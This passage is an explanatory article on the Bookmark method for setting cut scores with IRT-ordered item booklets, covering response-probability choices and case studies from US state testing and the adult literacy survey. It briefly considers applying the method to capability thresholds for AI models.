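# The Bookmark method and item-response-theory ordered booklets for setting AI capability cut scores

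## How the Bookmark method turns a judgement into a cut score

The Bookmark method is a way to set the pass mark on a test. Statisticians order the test's questions from easiest to hardest, using the answers of people who have already taken it. A panel of experts reads the questions in that order, and each expert marks the point after which a candidate who only just deserves to pass would probably no longer answer correctly. A statistical model then converts that point into a number. Most US states have used the method to decide which pupils count as "proficient", and South Korea first applied it in 2002, to the basic skills of third-year primary pupils.

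Any pass mark begins as a written description. An education board writes that a proficient ten-year-old can summarise a story and draw conclusions about its characters. A security agency might write that a piece of software "could materially help an attacker". Test results are numbers, so somebody has to decide which results satisfy the description. Testing specialists call the written account of what people in a category know and can do a performance level description. The cut score is the point on the scale that separates one category from the next.

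People often use "standard" for both the description of the required performance and the cut score, but Wyse (2009), in *A Comprehensive Item Response Theory Framework for Evaluating Standard Setting*, argues for keeping them apart. Policy boards usually write the standard before the panel meets, and the panel only translates it into a cut score, so "standard setting" is a misnomer for what the panel does. Cizek, Bunch and Koons (2004), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Performance Standards*, a training text for the profession, treat the categories as something this translation creates, not something the experts discover. They add that a panel normally just recommends a cut score, which the responsible board can adjust or reject.

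A performance level description covers everyone in a category, but the cut score marks only the category's lower edge. So the experts, or judges, picture a borderline test-taker, someone who only just belongs in the higher category. The North Carolina Department of Public Instruction had its judges think of "a just Level 4 student".

### What the method was meant to fix

The usual way to set a cut score in the mid-1990s was the Angoff method, which developed from a 1971 book chapter by the psychometrician William Angoff. For every item (a single scored question or task), each judge estimates the probability that a borderline test-taker would answer correctly. The sum of a judge's estimates is the score that judge expects the borderline test-taker to get. If the estimates on a three-item test are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, the expected score is 1.9 out of 3. The cut score is the average of all the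 judges' expected scores.

*The Bookmark Procedure for Setting Cut-Scores and Finalizing Performance Standards* (Lin, 2006), an independent review, collects the complaints against Angoff's method. The work is tedious because judges need a fresh estimate for every item at every performance level. Judges also tend to overestimate success on hard items and underestimate it on easy ones. In 1993, Shepard, Glaser and Bohrnstedt called the method "fundamentally flawed", arguing that hardly anyone can estimate such probabilities for a hypothetical student. Angoff also had multiple-choice questions in mind, while tests in the 1990s increasingly included essays and worked solutions. The US national school assessment used one procedure for its multiple-choice items and another for its open-ended ones, and the two led to widely different cut scores, according to the National Research Council's *Measuring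 Literacy* (2005), the report of an expert committee that later used the Bookmark method to set levels for adult literacy.

Lewis, Mitzel and Green introduced the Bookmark method in 1996 to address these problems. They wanted to simplify the judges' mental task and let them consider multiple-choice and written tasks together. They also wanted to tie the judgement directly to the statistical model behind the test, and the test's content to the performance level descriptions. For one of the committee's literacy booklets, which had 71 items and three cut scores, each judge needed to place only three bookmarks per round, instead of making the 213 probability estimates the Angoff method would have required. Cizek and colleagues compare the new task to a classic perception experiment in which a stimulus slowly grows stronger and the subject reports when they notice a difference.

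Researchers dispute whether the Bookmark method changed the judge's mental task as much as it changed the paperwork. Wyse classes the method as a descendant of Angoff's, since a judge still has to compare a probability with a threshold at each item. The method's developers and their allies reply that ordering the items turns the task into finding a place along a scale. Both descriptions seem fair. The judge never writes down a probability, but the bookmark means little unless the judge has some sense of what a two-thirds chance looks like.

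### Ability, difficulty and the location of an item

Counting correct answers is enough to order items by difficulty if everyone answers every item, but large assessments often give different people different questions. In the 1992 National Adult Literacy Survey, no participant answered the whole set, so raw percentages would not have distinguished an easy item from one that happened to go to able people.

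Item response theory (IRT) deals with this by placing test-takers and items on one scale. It is a family of models that give the probability of success on an item from the test-taker's ability and the item's properties. The version that matters most here, the two-parameter logistic model, is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability of success, and θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, expressed as a position on the scale. The other two quantities are properties of the item. P rises with ability along an S-shaped curve, from near 0 to near 1.

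The difficulty, b, shifts this curve left or right without changing its shape. When θ equals b, the exponent is zero and P is one half, so b is the ability at which a test-taker has an even chance of success. The discrimination, a, sets how steeply the curve climbs around that point. A test-taker whose ability is one unit above an item's difficulty succeeds 62% of the time when a = 0.5, 73% when a = 1, and 88% when a = 2. An item with low discrimination does little to distinguish strong test-takers from weak ones, because weak test-takers succeed on it fairly often and strong ones fail fairly often.

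Analysts estimate a and b from the responses of many test-takers, a step called calibration. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so analysts conventionally set average ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, though testing programmes tend to report results on an easier-to-read scale with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100.

Two variations on the formula are common. In the Rasch model, every item has the same discrimination, so items differ only in difficulty. The three-parameter model adds a floor for lucky guesses on multiple-choice items. The Bookmark method's designers used that model for calibration but set the guessing term to zero when they worked out where to place items, because they wanted judges to consider what a student knows and ignore luck. Some sources also include a constant in the formula. NCES's *The Two-Parameter Logistic Model* (2008), from the statistics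 agency of the US Department of Education, multiplies a by 1.7, but this changes only the notation, and the curves are the same once a is rescaled.

The model defines an item's difficulty as the point where the chance of success is 50%, but few people would say that somebody who fails half the time "can do" a task. The Bookmark method therefore needs a response probability (RP), the chance of success that counts as being able to do an item. Most programmes use 67%, though specialists still argue over this choice. RP50, RP67 and RP80 are shorthand for response probabilities of 50%, 67% and 80%.

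An item's location is the ability at which success on it reaches the chosen RP. To find it, set P equal to RP in the formula and solve for θ:

1/RP = 1 + exp(−a(θ − b))

(1 − RP)/RP = exp(−a(θ − b))

θ = b + (1/a) ln(RP/(1 − RP))

At RP50 the logarithm is zero, and location and difficulty coincide. With a = 1, RP67 puts the location 0.71 above the difficulty and RP80 puts it 1.39 above. (Using exactly two thirds in place of 0.67 gives 0.69, which accounts for small discrepancies between published tables.)

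Consider five items, all with a = 1:

| Item | Difficulty b | Location at RP67 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −0.29 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 2.01 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 2.81 |

Since the discriminations are equal, changing the RP moves every item by the same amount and keeps their order the same. With unequal discriminations, which item is harder can depend on the RP. The Council of Europe's guidance on language examinations shows two curves that cross, so that one item is the harder of the pair at RP50 and the easier at RP75. For example, an item with b = 0 and a = 1 has locations of 0 at RP50 and 1.10 at RP75, while a steeper item with b = 0.3 and a = 2 has locations of 0.30 and 0.85. The first item moves further because its slope is gentler, so a test-taker needs more additional ability to go from a 50% to a 75% chance of answering it correctly.

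### The ordered item booklet

Judges work from an ordered item booklet, which has one item per page, arranged by location from easiest to hardest. A typical page shows the page number in bold, the item's number in the original test, its location (the ability needed for a two-thirds chance of success), and the question with its correct answer. Cizek and colleagues reproduce page 35 of the booklet for a high-school reading test. It contains question 22 from the original test, about newspaper coverage of a fire in Yellowstone, which has a location of 1.725. Judges also get an item map, which lists all the items in order and has room for notes on what each one measures and why it is harder than the ones before.

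A task with partial credit appears in the booklet once for each point it can earn, so a written answer worth up to three points gets three pages, which may be far apart. The location of a score point is the ability at which a test-taker has a 67% chance of earning at least that many points. (An extended IRT model gives a probability for each possible score, and this chance is the sum of the probabilities for that score and all higher ones.) Each page shows the scoring rule and usually a sample answer that earned that score, so judges can see what separates two points from three.

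Cizek and colleagues use a British reading test for 11-year-olds as their worked example. It had 37 items, 27 worth one point each and ten worth two or three, for a total of 50 points, so the booklet had 50 pages. One three-point task appeared on pages 29, 40 and 47, with locations of 0.12, 1.92 and 4.16. Almost any reasonably able pupil could earn at least one point on it, but hardly any pupil could be expected to earn all three.

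Programmes differ on how they sort the pages. Cizek and colleagues and Lin both describe sorting by b, which is harmless when discriminations are equal. The National Research Council committee tried three response probabilities and prepared a separate booklet for each, with the items ordered by their difficulty at that RP. This practice is more consistent, because judges are asked about the chosen RP and the pages should get harder at that RP.

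The booklet can be any set of calibrated items that represents the test's content and range of difficulty, even if no one has taken those items together as a test. Often it is an intact test form, which has the advantage that judges review the questions on which people will pass or fail. The South Carolina Department of Education's *2017 Grade 3 Reading SC READY Standard Setting Report* (2017) describes a 49-item booklet that included questions from an older test to fill item gaps, which are stretches of the ability scale where no item is located. Gaps matter because a bookmark can only go between two pages. The five-item booklet has no item between 1.11 and 2.01, so a judge who thinks the boundary belongs at 1.3 and another who thinks it belongs at 1.9 will put their bookmarks in the same place.

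### A session, round by round

The developers recommended a panel of 24 judges for each subject and grade, and at least 18. Organisers look for people who know both the subject and the kind of person who takes the test, and in state testing they also try to represent the state's regions and communities. They split the panel into three or four small groups so that everyone gets to speak. Each group's leader trains separately beforehand and is meant to keep the discussion going without steering it to a result.

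A full session can take four days, the first for training the leaders. On the second day, judges learn the purpose of the test and the consequences of its results, then take the test themselves. They review the items and scoring rules, then go through the ordered booklet page by page, discussing what each item measures and why it is harder than the one before. Using the performance level descriptions, they decide what a person at each level should have mastered.

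In the first round, each judge starts at page one with the borderline test-taker for the lowest level in mind and asks whether that person would have at least a 67% chance of getting the item right. The early answers should be yes. The judge turns pages until the answer is no, puts the bookmark there, and continues from that page with the next level up. Setting three cut scores, which divide test-takers into four categories, takes three bookmarks and one pass through the booklet. The Council of Europe recommends that judges read to the end regardless and feel free to move earlier bookmarks as they go.

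In the second round, the judges in each group compare their bookmarks. Each judge marks every place in the booklet where a colleague put a bookmark, and the group discusses only the pages between the first and last markers, where the judges disagree. The judges then reset their bookmarks independently and do not have to agree.

Before the third round, the organisers present impact data, the percentage of test-takers who would fall in each category if the current median bookmarks became final. A panel that learns half the population would fall below its "basic" level may want to reconsider its bookmarks, or may decide they were right. The whole panel discusses the figures, then each judge places a last set of bookmarks alone, and the median of these is the panel's recommendation.

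The literacy committee's first session, in July 2004, followed this pattern. Its 42 judges, all from adult education and adult literacy, sat at nine tables of four or five. They had just under two hours to discuss the first-round bookmarks, and they knew that the committee would make the final decision. The committee had deliberately kept concrete examples, such as reading a bus schedule, out of the performance level descriptions because such examples tend to pull bookmarks towards particular items. Many judges said that a few examples would have helped. Some also worried about the item gap again, because the survey had too few hard items for a confident line between "intermediate" and "advanced".

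When the bookmarks are final, some or all of the judges usually revise the performance level descriptions, using the items before each bookmark as evidence of what people at that level can do. This revision brings the descriptions into line with the cut scores they helped set, so agreement between the two afterwards is weak evidence that the panel read the original descriptions correctly.

### From a bookmark to a number

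Suppose a judge places the bookmark after the third item in the five-item booklet. The judge is saying that a borderline test-taker has at least a 67% chance of answering each of items 1, 2 and 3 correctly, and less than a 67% chance on item 4. The borderline test-taker's ability is therefore at least 1.11 but below 2.01. The common rule is to use the location of the last item before the bookmark, which gives a cut score of 1.11, or 611 on the easier-to-read scale.

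Other programmes calculate the cut differently. According to *Reconsidering the Cut Score of Korean National Medical Licensing Examination*, the first South Korean use of the method took the location of the marked item itself as the initial cut. If judges mark the first item that the borderline test-taker would probably fail, as the literacy committee's judges did, that rule gives 2.01. The cut can also be the midpoint between that item and the one before it, which here is 1.56. Olsen and Smith (2008), in *Cross Validating Modified Angoff and Bookmark Standard Setting for a Home Inspection*, report that the psychometrician Mark Reckase recommended this kind of averaging in 2006. He reasoned that if the judge's intended boundary lies between two items, the location of the lower one will tend to fall short of it.

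With five items, the choice of rule makes a large difference. If abilities follow a normal distribution, about 13% of test-takers are above 1.11 and about 2% are above 2.01, though both cuts come from the same judgement. A real booklet has many more pages, and the gaps between them are usually smaller. In a sample table from the Council of Europe, two neighbouring pages near the cut are 0.21 apart. Even so, a published cut score is hard to interpret without knowing which rule produced it.

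The method produces an ability, which programmes that report plain scores must then convert to an expected score. They do this by adding up a borderline test-taker's chances of success on all the items, because such a test-taker will sometimes fail an item before the bookmark and sometimes succeed on one after it. At an ability of 1.11, the chances of success on the five items are 89%, 79%, 67%, 45% and 27%, which add up to an expected score of 3.07. Counting the pages before the bookmark would have given nearly the same score in this example.

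That is luck, as the British reading test shows. None of the twelve judges who marked its lowest level went past page 6, yet the cut score came to about 15 points out of 50, because a pupil at that ability picks up many points from the 44 pages that follow. Cizek and colleagues warn against reading the cut score off the page count. Olsen and Smith nevertheless describe a 120-question certification test for home inspectors that used the average page count of five judges as the recommended pass mark. A pass mark set this way uses IRT at most to order the items, and loses the link between the response probability and the result.

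In the same British data, the booklet was ordered by b. Seven judges chose page 6, three chose page 5 and two chose page 2. The item on page 5 discriminated less well than the one on page 6, so its location was higher, at −1.49 against −1.52. The judges who chose page 6 therefore set a slightly lower cut than those who chose page 5, although they expected slightly more of the borderline pupil.

The cut score also depends somewhat on how the judges' cuts are combined. Cizek and colleagues take the mean, which they give as −1.594, although the twelve locations they list average −1.65. The median is −1.52. The two judges who stopped at page 2, with a location of −2.35, account for nearly all of the difference between the mean and the median. Using the median prevents a couple of outlying judges from moving the cut score that far.

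If the method were applied to AI, the test-takers would be models, the items would be tasks such as finding a flaw in a piece of software, and calibration would use the successes and failures of many models. The cut score would represent a capability trigger, a level of dangerous capability at which an AI developer or regulator requires further safeguards. Judges would picture a model that barely warrants those safeguards and mark how far into the ordered tasks it should be likely to succeed.

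## What its use in US state testing shows

The Bookmark method was introduced in 1996, and by 2003, 31 US states had used it to set cut scores on their large-scale tests, according to a count Lin cites from Wisconsin's education department. Part of the demand came from the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, a federal law that penalised schools whose pupils did not make enough progress towards "proficient" on state tests. The law's goal was for every pupil to be proficient in reading and mathematics by 2014.

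The law left each state to decide what "proficient" meant. Robert Linn's *Performance Standards* (2003) compared the percentages of fourth-graders proficient in reading that states used as baselines for measuring progress. California's baseline was 13.6% and Colorado's was 77.5%, but Colorado counted its "partially proficient" pupils as proficient for federal purposes. On the national reading assessment, which applies one standard everywhere, the states' percentages ranged only from 14% to 47%.

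Each state also needed at least 28 cut scores. Federal rules require at least three ordered levels, as Feldberg notes in *An Experimental Study of Standard Setting Methods for Diagnostic Profiles*, so each test needs at least two cuts. States must test two subjects every year in grades 3 to 8 and once in high school.

The Bookmark method suited state testing because judges can set all of a test's cuts in one pass through a booklet of mixed items. Organisers can also combine several versions of a test, and booklets have held up to 110 score points, according to Lin. In one early application, 20 panels set cuts in reading, language arts and mathematics for grades 3 to 10.

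The federal law cannot explain the method's use in all 31 states, though, because the law took effect in 2002 and Kentucky had already used the method for tests introduced in 2000. States had been moving towards reporting results by level since the 1990s, when an earlier federal law, Goals 2000, encouraged it.

### South Carolina's reading cut

In February 2017, South Carolina used the Bookmark method to set a cut score for third-grade reading. Under a new state law, students who scored at the lowest level would have to repeat the year unless they qualified for an exemption. Twenty-five judges, most of them classroom teachers, spent two days deciding where that level should end. Data Recognition Corporation, which ran the meeting, lists the location of all 49 booklet items in its *Reading Grade 3 Standard Setting Report*, so readers can follow the cut from round to round.

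The judges used RP50. The company asked them to find the last item that 50 out of 100 borderline pupils would answer correctly, and they put the bookmark on that item. The state used the Rasch model, so at RP50 each item's location equalled its difficulty. The panel's result was the median of the five tables' medians.

| Round | Median page | Lowest and highest page | Location of the median page |
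|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2 and 16 | −1.24 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 and 14 | −1.25 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 and 11 | −1.55 |

The judges agreed more closely with each round. Between the first two rounds, the median fell by two pages but the cut hardly changed, because the items on pages 10 to 12 are almost equally difficult. In the last round, the median fell by another four pages and the cut fell by 0.31. Before that round, the judges had heard the other tables' reasons and seen for the first time what percentage of pupils would fall in the lowest level. The final cut put 5.3% of pupils there.

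Nobody can tell from these figures how much of the drop came from the arguments and how much from the percentages. Lin quotes a warning from the psychometrician Gregory Cizek that group discussion and impact data mainly pull a cut score towards current performance. That may be sensible when the penalty is repeating a year, but it means the final cut reflects both the judges' reading of the performance level description and how many failures they would accept.

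The company also used the second-round bookmarks to estimate how much the cut would vary with a different set of judges, and got a standard error of 0.03. In the next round, the same judges moved their cut by ten times that amount. This kind of standard error accounts for the choice of judges but not for the effect of what the organisers show them.

The choice of RP50 also affected which cuts were possible. Under the Rasch model, RP67 would have raised every location by 0.71, putting the easiest item in the booklet at −1.23, so no bookmark in that booklet could have produced a cut as low as −1.55. To set that cut, the judges would have needed easier items or a bookmark placed before the first page.

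All 25 judges said they were very satisfied with the psychometrician who led the meeting, and 24 said the time for placing bookmarks was about right in at least the first round.

### Comparisons with other methods

Few researchers had compared the Bookmark method with the one it was replacing. In 2006 Karantonis and Sireci reviewed the literature and called the method one of the most popular for setting standards, but wrote that "research to support the method is scarce", as Olsen and Smith report. According to Lin, most of the existing research came from the method's developers and their colleagues.

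A 2002 study by Buckendahl, Smith, Impara and Plake compared the Bookmark method with a simplified Angoff method on a 69-item mathematics test for seventh-graders in a Midwestern school district. Twelve teachers used the Angoff method, answering yes or no to whether a barely proficient pupil would get each item right. Eleven others placed bookmarks. After two rounds, the mean cut was 33.42 items for the Angoff panel and 35.64 for the Bookmark panel. (Olsen and Smith give the Bookmark figure as 33.64.) The standard deviations were 10.96 for Angoff and 8.66 for Bookmark, and Lin takes the smaller spread as evidence that the Bookmark method produces better agreement.

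The panels were too small for these numbers to support much. The difference between the means has a standard error of about 4 items, so the study could easily have missed a real gap of 5. Chance could also explain the difference in spread. In the first round, the Angoff judges had agreed more closely, with a standard deviation of 7.79 against 11.03 for the Bookmark judges. Teachers in both groups were about equally confident in their cuts, but the Bookmark group finished faster.

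The study also left out the parts of the Bookmark method that depend on item response theory. Buckendahl and colleagues ordered the items by the percentage of pupils who had answered them correctly in a pilot, and set the cut score at the number of items before the bookmark. Wyse points out that because they set no response probability, each teacher had to decide what counted as mastery, which makes the result hard to generalise to ordinary Bookmark panels.

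A 2008 comparison by Davis and colleagues, on an international licensing exam, used RP67. Thirty-four judges used both the Angoff and Bookmark methods, and the mean cuts were within two points of each other. But judges who set an Angoff cut first may try to match it with their bookmarks. Wyse writes that both panels began with Angoff, while Olsen and Smith write that one panel began with each method, so it is unclear how far the study guarded against this. A trial for the national assessment in 2005 found slightly lower cuts with a variant of the Bookmark method than with Angoff.

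Even a close match between methods would be limited evidence for a cut score, because two panels can share the same mistaken idea of a borderline pupil. Davis-Becker and Buckendahl (2011), in *Using the results of multiple standard setting methods to inform policy*, argue that similar results from different methods support the reliability of a cut score, not its validity.

Kentucky's results were much further apart. The state set cuts on 18 tests with three methods, none of them Angoff. One was the Bookmark method. In the contrasting groups method, teachers sort pupils they know into levels, and the cut goes between the typical scores of neighbouring groups. In the Jaeger-Mills method, judges rate pupils' test performance as a whole. Committees of teachers then considered all three results and recommended a final cut. Green, Trimble and Lewis published the comparison in 2003, and Robert Linn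 reproduces the percentages of pupils who would have been proficient or better under each cut:

| Test | Bookmark | Contrasting groups | Jaeger-Mills | Committee's cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary reading | 56.5% | 29.4% | 15.3% | 57.2% |
| Middle school reading | 61.0% | 22.7% | 10.5% | 51.0% |
| High school reading | 27.1% | 26.3% | 12.0% | 27.5% |
| Elementary mathematics | 35.2% | 19.5% | 20.7% | 31.2% |
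| Middle school mathematics | 19.8% | 25.9% | 17.7% | 25.2% |
| High school mathematics | 10.9% | 25.9% | 10.9% | 26.3% |

In elementary reading, the Bookmark cut made more than three times as many pupils proficient as the Jaeger-Mills cut. The Bookmark method gave the highest percentage of proficient pupils on 12 of the 18 tests, but it was not lenient in high school mathematics. Across all 18 tests, the standard deviation between methods averaged 10.8 percentage points. Linn notes that even 4 points would be large compared with the yearly improvement the federal law was likely to demand of schools.

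The measurement researcher Richard Jaeger had found similarly large disagreements in an earlier review of 32 comparisons between other methods, where changing the method typically changed the failure rate by a factor of almost three. The Kentucky committees' results were closest to the Bookmark result on 12 tests. This could mean teachers found it the most reasonable of the three, but it doesn't show that the other two were wrong. Two of the comparison's three authors, Green and Lewis, had also helped develop the Bookmark method.

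### Smarter Balanced and after

In 2014 a consortium of states called Smarter Balanced used the method on a much larger scale. The states planned to share English and mathematics tests for seven grades. Each test had four levels and so needed three cut scores, making 42 in all. Smarter Balanced's *Achievement Level Setting Final Report* (2015) describes a workshop in Dallas with 482 judges, each assigned to one subject and grade. Daniel Lewis, who co-developed the method, trained them. Like the judges in South Carolina, they used RP50, according to *Review of Smarter Balanced Achievement Level Setting* (Willhoft, 2014), a presentation by the consortium's director. So at least two prominent programmes have departed from the usual RP67.

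The consortium also invited the public to take part online, and 2,660 people each proposed a cut for Level 3, the equivalent of proficient, on one test. For third-grade mathematics, their cut would have classed 54% of pupils as proficient. The Dallas panel applied the same method to the same test, and its cut would have classed 39% as proficient, 15 percentage points fewer, although its members had seen the online result before they finished.

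The Dallas results were also inconsistent across grades. All the English tests shared a scale. The fourth-grade panel set the Level 3 cut at 470 and the fifth-grade panel set it at 450, so a fifth-grader could have been proficient with a lower score than a fourth-grader needed. A smaller group of 64 judges then reviewed the grades together and raised the fifth-grade cut to 494, which reduced the share of proficient pupils from 64% to 47%. The group made 20 changes in all.

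At the end of the workshop, less than a week before the review, 97% of the judges had said they were confident or very confident about their Level 3 bookmarks. Confidence among judges who have each seen only one grade is not a good test of whether the cuts make sense as a set.

The consortium's staff proposed somewhat higher cuts in English and lower ones in mathematics, partly to bring the two subjects into line with each other and with results from the national assessment. The states' education chiefs, who made the final decision, approved these cuts in November 2014. Two participants told Education Week (2014) that the final cuts were very close to the panels' recommendations. That was true in third grade, where the share of proficient pupils changed by about two percentage points or less in both subjects. In seventh-grade mathematics, however, the share rose from 19% after the workshop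 to 23% after the review across grades, and then to 33% under the cuts the chiefs approved.

Pennsylvania's officials changed a panel's results in the other direction. According to the state's teachers' union, PSEA, the education department averaged the Bookmark cuts with those from another method, then raised them by a quarter of a standard error. The union, which opposed the change, calculated that more than 25,000 pupils across six tests missed a "proficient" result because of it. A state's published cut can therefore differ from what its Bookmark panel recommended.

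South Carolina's panel used the method in 2017, after the Smarter Balanced exercise. The count of 31 states does not show how many use the method in 2026, because states have replaced many of their tests since 2003. A cut score can also stay in force for years after a panel recommends it.

### Whether the cuts are right

State testing shows at least that the method is practical. Panels of teachers can learn it, set several cuts in a few days and usually end up closer together than they started. They also tend to support the results. After Alaska set cuts for its high school graduation exam, 88% of the judges said they would defend those cuts, although some disagreed with the order of the items.

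Lin goes further and gives the method full marks for identifying "the true standard", because its cuts usually have small standard errors. In the early applications, these averaged 0.07 to 0.08 of a standard deviation in pupils' scores. But a small standard error only shows that similar panels would probably choose similar cuts under the same conditions. Lin concedes that nobody can be sure where the true cut lies. Robert Linn doubts that a true cut exists, and cites a broad consensus among specialists that no method, however well applied, will find a "true" standard.

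A cut score can still be more or less useful for a decision. A state that holds back pupils below a certain score can ask how many of them would have coped with the next grade, and how many of the pupils it promoted could not. Lin found hardly any evidence of this kind for the Bookmark method, and this was the only one of ten criteria on which Lin gave it the lowest mark. Other standard-setting methods lack this evidence too, because researchers would have to follow pupils for years, and many leave school or move away. Lin suggests that such studies would be easier in the lower grades, where the next year's schoolwork could reveal both kinds of mistake. Researchers would still have to estimate how the pupils who were held back would have done if promoted.

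## The argument over 50, 67 or 80 percent

South Carolina and Smarter Balanced used a response probability of 50%, most Bookmark programmes use 67%, and the 1992 adult literacy survey used 80%. Changing the RP changes the location of every item, so the same bookmark produces a different cut score. In the five-item example, a bookmark after the third item gives these cuts, if abilities follow a normal distribution:

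| RP | Cut score | Test-takers above the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.40 | 34% |
| 67% | 1.11 | 13% |
| 80% | 1.79 | 4% |

However, a judge who did the task perfectly would move the bookmark to suit the response probability. Suppose the judge pictures a borderline test-taker with an ability of 1.2, whose chances on the five items are 90%, 80%, 69%, 48% and 29%. At RP67 the judge should stop after item 3, which gives a cut of 1.11. At RP80 the judge should stop one item earlier, but the cut hardly changes because item 2 now has a location of 1.19. At RP50 the judge should again stop after item 3, and the cut is only 0.40 because of the wide gap before item 4. In a long booklet with closely spaced items, all three cuts would be close to 1.2.

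The choice of response probability (RP) would hardly matter if judges fully adjusted for it. Baldwin (2018), in *Some Problems With the Analytical Argument in Support of RP67*, notes that judges in experiments have not done so, which suggests that they are not making the judgement the method requires.

### Changes in the order of the items

The RP can also affect which items come before the bookmark, since items with unequal discriminations can swap order. For example, item A might have a discrimination of 0.5 and a difficulty of 0, and item B a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty of 0.5. At RP50, A comes first. At an RP of two thirds, A's location is 1.39 and B's is 0.85, so B comes first. They swap places at an RP of about 58%.

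In real booklets, item order tends to change only slightly with the RP. In 2004 Beretvas compared item orders at RPs of one half, two thirds and four fifths, and Lin reports that correlations between pairs of orders ranged from 0.93 to 0.99. If these are rank correlations, a typical item in a 50-page booklet would move by about two pages at 0.99 and about five at 0.93. A five-page shift could matter for an item near the bookmark, but would make no difference for one far from it.

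In the adult literacy survey, the difficulty order of some tasks changes with the RP. Kolstad's *Literacy Levels and the 80 Percent Response Probability Convention*, a chapter of the survey's technical manual, lists the locations of 17 reading tasks at several RPs. Between RP50 and RP80, three pairs of neighbouring tasks swap places and the other 11 tasks keep their positions. One pair consists of stating the argument of a long newspaper story and finding two behaviours in an article that meet a condition. Stating the argument is slightly easier at RP50 (278 against 281 on the survey's scale of 0 to 500) but clearly harder at RP80 (329 against 317).

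The distances between items can change more than their order. *The Basis of Scale Anchoring in Item Mapping* (Kolstad, 2018), prepared for the board that oversees the national school assessment, gives a made-up example in which a judge places two bookmarks. Going from RP50 to RP65 raises the lower cut by 13 points, from 162 to 175, and the upper one by 34, from 252 to 286, which widens the category between them.

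### The 1992 adult literacy survey

The survey's designers did not use the Bookmark method, but their results show how much an RP can matter. They located every task at RP80 and divided the scale into five levels, with boundaries at 225, 275, 325 and 375, where task demands seemed to shift. The first report put 47% of adults in the bottom two levels for reading prose. Yet most adults in those levels said they read and wrote English "well" or "very well". In 1994 Sticht and Armstrong suggested that the 80% criterion might be one reason for the discrepancy.

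Kolstad, who worked at NCES, investigated by recalculating the levels at other RPs. An average prose task has a location of 269 at RP80 but 225 at RP50. Subtracting the difference from every boundary would have been too crude, because tasks with different discriminations move by different amounts. So Kolstad took 71 prose tasks, some of them from an earlier study of job-seekers, and measured their difficulty at 15 different RPs. A regression at each RP then predicted difficulty from four features of a task:

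- the kind of search it required
- how plausible the wrong answers in the text were
- how abstract the requested information was
- how readable the text was

Kolstad next made up a set of typical tasks for each level, whose average predicted location at RP80 fell in the middle of that level. Predicting the locations again at another RP gave new averages, and the points halfway between neighboring averages became the new boundaries. Each level therefore kept roughly the same kind of task, and only the required chance of success changed.

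| RP | Boundaries between levels | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 225, 275, 325, 375 | 20% | 27% | 32% | 18% | 3% |
| 65% | 202, 250, 297, 345 | 13% | 19% | 30% | 26% | 12% |
| 50% | 183, 230, 274, 320 | 9% | 13% | 24% | 30% | 24% |
| 20% | 142, 185, 223, 261 | 5% | 5% | 10% | 19% | 62% |

Moving from RP80 to RP50 reduces the share of adults in the bottom two levels from 47% to 22%, a difference of about 48 million people in a population of 191 million. The share in the top level grows eightfold. Even going from RP80 to RP65 moves the level boundaries by 23 to 30 points, while the survey's estimate of average prose literacy had a standard error of only 0.7 points.

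The same increase in RP also moves the boundaries more when the RP is already high. Going from 50% to 55% moves them by 6 to 8 points, while going from 80% to 85% moves them by 11 to 14. The S-shaped curve flattens as it approaches certainty, so each further gain in the probability of success takes more ability.

Changing the RP does not change anyone's estimated literacy. The National Research Council committee pointed out that the reanalysis keeps the everyday meaning of "able to do" the same while the RP changes. A report could truthfully state both that 20% of adults fall short of the first boundary when the standard is 80% success and that 9% fall short when it is 50%. The reanalysis shows that the percentages are easy to misread without the RP, but not that RP80 put anyone in the wrong level.

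People misread the tasks' scale values. In 1993 the New York Times reported that about half of those tested could not answer a question harder than the examples it printed, one of which was a task about repairing an appliance. Kolstad notes that 52% of adults had scored at least 275, the score that corresponds to an 80% chance of success on that task, but 72% had answered it correctly. The first survey report had included a chart of tasks and their scale values without mentioning the response probability used to set them.

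The committee gives another example, a task that asks people to write a short letter about an error on a credit card bill. The task falls in Level 3 at RP80, with a location of 280, but in Level 2 at RP67 and RP50, with locations of 264 and 246. The committee estimates that 55% of the people in Level 2 would write the letter correctly, so the task's placement in Level 3 at RP80 does not mean that people in Level 2 cannot do it.

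### How the national assessment changed its convention

The literacy survey inherited RP80 from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, the US school assessment. In a 1982 paper, Bock, Mislevy and Woodson called the point of 80% success on an item its "mastery threshold". Albert Beaton of the Educational Testing Service, which ran the assessment, adopted this value to describe what pupils at different points on the 1984 reading scale could do. Kolstad calls the choice "admittedly arbitrary". The Educational Testing Service then used it in a 1985 survey of young adults, and the designers of the 1992 literacy survey kept it so they could compare the results.

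By then the school assessment had changed its convention. When the company's staff tried RP80 on the 1986 mathematics test, too few items had locations near the top of the scale to describe the best pupils, so they used 65%, the midpoint between 50% and 80%. The assessment's governing board later also found few sample questions at RP65 to illustrate its "advanced" level, so it used RP50 for the illustrations.

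Eugene Johnson, the assessment's technical director, defended the 65% convention (RP65) in a 1994 memo. He accepted that the number was arbitrary, but considered it a reasonably high chance of success that also matched what pupils could do. Even at RP65, the top score on most of the 1992 writing tasks was located far above the level of nearly all pupils. At RP80, the second-highest score would probably have been beyond nearly all of them too.

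In 1995 the assessment adopted two values, 65% for questions that pupils answered in their own words and 74% for multiple-choice questions, where they could guess. A mathematical argument by the statistician Huynh Huynh gave some support to these values, but Kolstad writes that the decision was also based on an intuitive judgement about which values best represented pupils' reading.

A shortage of hard questions is a poor reason to change what "can do" means. Lowering the RP gives a board more examples for its top level, but pupils at that level are then less likely to answer them correctly. Writing harder questions or admitting that the test has few of them would have solved the problem without changing what the scale means.

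The OECD uses 67% in its Survey of Adult Skills, although two earlier international literacy surveys used 80%. It chose 67% because it wanted proficiency levels to mean much the same as they do in PISA, its assessment of 15-year-olds.

### Huynh's argument for two thirds

Huynh (1998), in *On Score Locations of Binary and Partial Credit Items*, offered a mathematical reason to choose a particular value. The argument begins with item information, which measures how much an answer helps to pin down a test-taker's ability. In the two-parameter model it is

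I = a²P(1 − P)

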